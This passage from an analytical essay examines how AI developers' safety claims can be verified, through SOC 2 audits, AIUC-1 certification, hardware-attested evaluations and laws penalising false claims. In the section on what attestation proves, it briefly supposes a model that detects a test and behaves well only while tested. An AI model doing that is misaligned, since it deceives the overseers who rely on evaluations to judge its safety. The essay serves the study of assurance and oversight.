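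These choices are ordinary, and METR's report states them clearly. But a developer about to share an unreleased model with METR might have wanted the report to cover the confidentiality category too, although many of the security controls also help protect confidential information. The report doesn't cover the quality of METR's evaluations, but someone who saw "SOC 2" beside an evaluator's name could easily think that an accountant had checked its tests of AI models.

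The auditor limits a SOC 2 report to readers who know enough about the system and about the limits of such controls, but people without that knowledge can still see a SOC 2 badge on a website.

### Doubts about SOC 2 reports

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused the startup Delve of faking compliance for its customers (*Delve*, 2026). Delve sold software that helped companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. The writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the auditors then signed them. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and said its reports looked alike because they followed standard industry templates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability.

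These allegations come from someone whose identity and motives readers can't check. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. Pawlicki describes the same general problem, with vendors allegedly promising favourable opinions and drafting reports for accountants who did no examination, but says that most SOC work is done properly.

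Practitioners quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* have similar worries. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says that some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, and similarity alone doesn't prove much. METR's report, for example, contains whole paragraphs about the limits of internal controls that would fit any company. Identical text in the parts that ought to differ, such as the system description or the faults the auditor found, would be stronger evidence of a fake.

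SOC 2 is backed by licensed professionals, written standards and peer review, none of which exist for the term "red-teamed". If cheap reports can still threaten SOC 2's credibility, licensing auditors will not be enough to protect the credibility of their opinions on AI safety. As in Gujarat, the company being audited for SOC 2 picks and pays its auditor. Many companies also want the report only because a customer's contract requires one.

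### SOC 2 paired with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certification, AIUC-1, which tests how an agent behaves. Schellman, which delivers the combined service, advertises "cyber and AI risk assurance in a single examination". According to the Journal of Accountancy, the service is in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

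*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, describes AIUC-1. The certification has more than 50 controls on subjects such as safety, security and reliability. An auditor collects evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are an improvement on a yearly report because a vendor may replace the model inside its agent several times a year.

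AIUC-1 is already in use without the SOC 2 half. In August KPMG (2026) announced that one of its agents had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. That total can sound more reassuring than it should. If an agent passed 900 independent tests, 100 for each of nine kinds of failure, it could still fail almost 3% of the time on any one kind.

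As with SOC 2, the vendor makes important choices. Zeltser notes that the framework doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can decide what the agent includes and pick which agent to have tested. The vendor also chooses the auditor. His biggest concern is that AIUC itself writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies whose clients paid them for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

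AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, since it loses money when a certified agent causes damage. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the policy. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 from a client and insured its agent for up to $1 million. If an overlooked fault added two percentage points to the chance of a full claim, certifying the agent anyway would cost AIUC $20,000 on average, which is less than it earned. If the fault added ten points, the average cost would be $100,000, and AIUC would do better to refuse. The incentive is strongest for faults that often lead to claims. It is weak for a rare disaster, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, and it disappears if the client doesn't buy the insurance.

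The combined examination looks quite useful for the hospital buying a note-taker, because it could cover the hospital's main worries, which are the supplier's handling of patient records and the agent's tendency to invent drug doses. The hospital would not learn from it whether Model X, the model inside the note-taker, could help someone make a pathogen.

An accountant could also examine the claim about red-teaming Model X, because the AICPA's attestation standards cover many subjects besides finance. But the standards require suitable criteria, and "extensively" doesn't provide any. The developer would first have to replace the sentence with specific statements about hours, versions and payments, which accountants are good at checking.

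### Proving which test ran

Technical attestation replaces some of the trust in people with trust in hardware or mathematics. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version at the University of Cambridge. Somewhat simplified, it has six steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The cloud provider starts a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a message stating which software the environment is running, and both parties check it.
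3. The auditor sends in the encrypted test, and the developer sends in the encrypted model. The auditor can't copy the model, and the developer can't train on the questions.
4. The software computes a hash of each, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different hash.
5. The environment runs the test, and the chip signs a record that ties the two hashes to the result. The record goes into a public log.
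6. When a customer uses the model in a similar environment, the software compares its hash with the log. Each answer arrives with a signature showing that it came from the model in the record.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed hardware. The developer would publish a mathematical proof that a model with a certain hash produced a certain result, and outsiders could verify it without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues say this approach is orders of magnitude slower than using sealed hardware.

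The researchers tested their own version on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's sealed environments had no graphics processors (GPUs), which normally run such models, so the researchers used ordinary processors and compressed each weight to four bits to save memory. They compared this setup with an uncompressed copy of the model on a GPU.

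| | Sealed environment | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The sealed run cost about 48 times as much per token and was about 110 times slower. Most of the difference came from running without a GPU, since sealing the environment only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

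At these rates, running 520 prompts with 500 tokens each would take 39 hours and cost $15, compared with 21 minutes and 31 cents on the GPU. A $15 cost would not deter developers from attesting a safety test. The bigger obstacle is that frontier models don't fit on one GPU, and according to Schnabl and colleagues, the protection did not extend across several GPUs in 2025.

One proposal would let a developer have a compressed copy of a model audited and then sell the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from it. That record would prove where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. In a prototype, their scores on a knowledge test differed by more than seven percentage points, partly because of the compression.

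Users must also trust whoever makes the sealed hardware, and researchers have broken such systems before. One remedy is to repeat the audit on hardware from several makers. Suppose each of three systems independently has a 5% chance of being broken. Someone would have to break all three to forge every record, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. But breaking any one of them would leak the model or the questions, and the chance of that rises from 5% with one system to 14% with three. Developers who worry more about theft than forgery would reasonably prefer a single system.

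### What the proof would show about Model X

Suppose Model X's developer ran 520 harmful prompts in a sealed environment and the record showed no harmful responses. A reader could be confident that this model was given these prompts and that the agreed program scored the answers. The reader could also use the record to detect whether the developer had tested the version from March and sold a different one in June.

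The signature wouldn't improve the test. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate would still be 0.57%. If the scoring program missed half the harmful answers, the chip would sign the wrong score. It would sign a misleading score if Model X detected the test and behaved well only while being tested. The hash might also cover only part of the product. If it covered only the weights, the developer could loosen the filters the next day without changing the hash.

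Six weeks of attacks by eight specialists are harder to attest than a fixed set of prompts. A sealed environment could record which model the specialists used and every message they sent, but a chip can't verify that the person typing is a virologist. The developer would need other kinds of attestation for the specialists' qualifications.

| Question about the testing | Officer's statement | Auditor's opinion | Technical attestation |
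|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Can name them | Can check contracts and qualifications | No evidence |
| Which version? | Can state it | Can check release records | Proof |
| What access, and for how long? | Can state it | Can check logs and invoices | Proof, for work inside the environment |
| Against what criterion? | Can state it | Can check that it came before the test | Proof, if the test program contains it |
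| With what result? | Can state it | Can compare it with the records | Proof of the score |
| Who checked the account? | Nobody outside | The auditor | Anyone with the right software |

A developer could also run fifty attested tests and advertise only the three that went best. The public log is a good defence if it has to include every run, because readers could then see the other forty-seven.

### What a false claim costs

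An auditor or a chip can show that a claim is false, but this deters a developer only if the developer loses something when it is caught. Suppose a developer could save $400,000 by skipping a round of outside testing and claiming to have done it. If the only consequence of getting caught were a $1 million penalty, lying would pay unless the chance of getting caught was above 40%. With a $10 million penalty, a chance above 4% would be enough to deter it.

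California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about their management of that risk. As *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, the ban also covers statements about how a developer is implementing its safety framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty is for each violation, so repeating a false sentence in several documents might increase the total fine. A California Legislature analysis says the penalty applies to large frontier developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but apparently not to a fine.

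The good-faith exemption seems sensible. Anthropic, for example, largely withdrew its first explanation of how its models broke into real companies' systems. If companies could be fined for every early account that turned out to be wrong, they would publish less, and later. The exemption also requires a statement to be reasonable, so a developer can't escape liability just because it sincerely believed something it never checked.

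The chance of getting caught is harder to raise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. Detection therefore depends largely on insiders. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that employees can now report large developers to the authorities for materially false or misleading statements about their frameworks. Someone who helped test Model X, for example, would know that the claimed six weeks of testing had lasted six days.

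SB 53 would often not apply to the claim about Model X, because this part of the law covers only claims about managing catastrophic risk. The claim would be covered if the testers checked whether the model would help with biological weapons. If they checked only for insults and bad medical advice, California could not use this part of the law, even if the developer had made up the testers.

Federal consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim on any subject if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The agency said the figure for general text was 53%.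 A few months earlier it had accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, and of saying it had trained the software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people.

The FTC's main weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it gets an order against the company, which faces heavy fines if it later breaks that order. This favors large AI developers over their customers, since the first false claim about a model may persuade a hospital to buy it.

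In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation doesn't establish that either company broke the law. The FTC can compel a company to produce internal records, so it could compare a model card with the testers' notes, which hardly any customer can do.

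Lying to investors can cost far more. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that the founder said AI was completing purchases when overseas workers were doing it by hand. Investors can also sue. If a false safety claim came to light and a developer's shares lost $2 billion in value, investors' claims could far exceed a $1 million fine.

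A claim in a share prospectus deserves more trust than the same claim in a launch post, because once a company has sold registered shares, buyers can sue it over a material falsehood in the registration documents without proving intent to mislead. Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research appeared in a prospectus, so the company had strong reason to word it carefully.

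These earlier cases concerned fairly definite claims about what a product could do or how it worked, which the regulator could check against the facts. None of them depended on the meaning of a term like "red-teamed" or "aligned".

### Can a vague label be false?

The claim that "independent third parties" red-teamed Model X would be false if nobody outside the company had tested it. A developer that hired three freelancers to test its model for an afternoon is a harder case, because it can defend the claim as literally true.

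The developer's lawyers would probably argue that "extensively" is puffery, the legal term for a boast too general for a sensible buyer to rely on. A café can advertise the world's best coffee without having to prove it. OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most aligned model may be close to puffery, though buyers know how to judge coffee and might reasonably think that a developer has measured alignment.

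The FTC would judge a safety claim by the impression the whole sentence gives, and it considers a claim deceptive if it misleads even a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a survey found that a third of buyers took "extensively red-teamed by independent third parties" to mean weeks of work by experts, the FTC could find the claim deceptive if the testing fell short of that. By the same reasoning, the agency's Green Guides, which explain how it applies the law to environmental marketing, warn companies against calling a product "eco-friendly" without qualification, because people read so much into the term that a company can hardly ever prove all of it. A vague word can therefore be easier to challenge than a precise one, if the regulator is willing to establish what people understand by it.

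Under US securities law, a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if it omits how little inquiry supports it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect such a statement to rest on some inquiry. A developer that told investors "We believe Model X is well aligned" after hardly testing it could mislead them in the same way.

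Promises are harder to challenge as false. When a developer says it will pause if a future model turns out to be dangerous, the statement is false only if the developer doesn't mean it at the time, so changing its mind two years later doesn't make the promise a lie.

The law can in principle apply to a vague label, but the regulator would need a survey, experts and perhaps several years to show what "red-teamed" means to buyers. A specific claim such as "eight specialists for six weeks" can be checked against the invoices. If a law punishes false statements but doesn't require specific ones, a cautious lawyer will tell the developer to replace such details with a word like "extensively". Penalties could therefore make model cards less informative unless the law also requires developers to report specifics. The regulator would then no longer need the survey, because the report would establish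 what the developer had claimed.

### The EU's rule on sustainability labels

European Union Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, restricts environmental claims without requiring proof that a claim misled anyone. A company may not show consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority set it up or it is based on a certification scheme. It also may not call a product "green" or "climate friendly" in general terms unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. The second rule doesn't apply if the company makes the claim specific in the same place, for example by stating on the package that all the energy used to make the product came from renewable sources.

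The certification scheme must develop its requirements with experts and other interested parties and publish them. It must be open on fair terms to every company that can comply and have a procedure for withdrawing the label. Someone competent and independent of both the company and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance.

AIUC-1 would probably fail that last condition if the EU applied the same rule to AI safety labels. Auditors collect some of the evidence, but AIUC owns the scheme and runs the technical tests itself. AIUC could comply by having the tests run by laboratories that it neither owns nor accredits.

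The directive also requires a company that advertises future environmental performance, such as carbon neutrality by 2040, to have a public and realistic plan with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert must check its progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Under an equivalent rule for "responsible scaling", Anthropic's dated goal for jailbreaking its own filters would have been a good start, but an outsider would have had to assess its progress. A roadmap of goals that a company describes as "not hard commitments" would have more trouble meeting the rule.

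The directive itself almost certainly doesn't reach safety labels on AI. It covers marks that promote a product's environmental or social characteristics, and although "social" includes some ethical commitments, it would be hard to read that term as covering tests of whether a model helps users with pathogens. The directive also protects consumers, while many users of model cards are businesses.

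The main attraction of extending the approach to AI is that it would shift the burden of proof to developers. A developer would have to establish its basis for saying "red-teamed" before using the word, and a regulator would no longer need to find out what buyers thought it meant. The cost would fall hardest on small developers and universities, which might have done good testing but couldn't afford a certificate. Similar worries helped to stall a companion proposal in 2025 that would have required companies to have explicit environmental claims verified in advance. Most of this cost would disappear if developers could use the word without a certificate when they state the facts beside it, as the directive allows for "green".

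The rule has applied for only ten weeks, so it is too early to know whether it works. The directive requires a certification scheme to be open, transparent and independently monitored, but it doesn't say how demanding the scheme's requirements must be, and that gap would matter more for AI than for packaging. If a scheme for AI required only 520 fixed prompts, run once, developers could earn its label honestly and still know almost nothing about rare harms.
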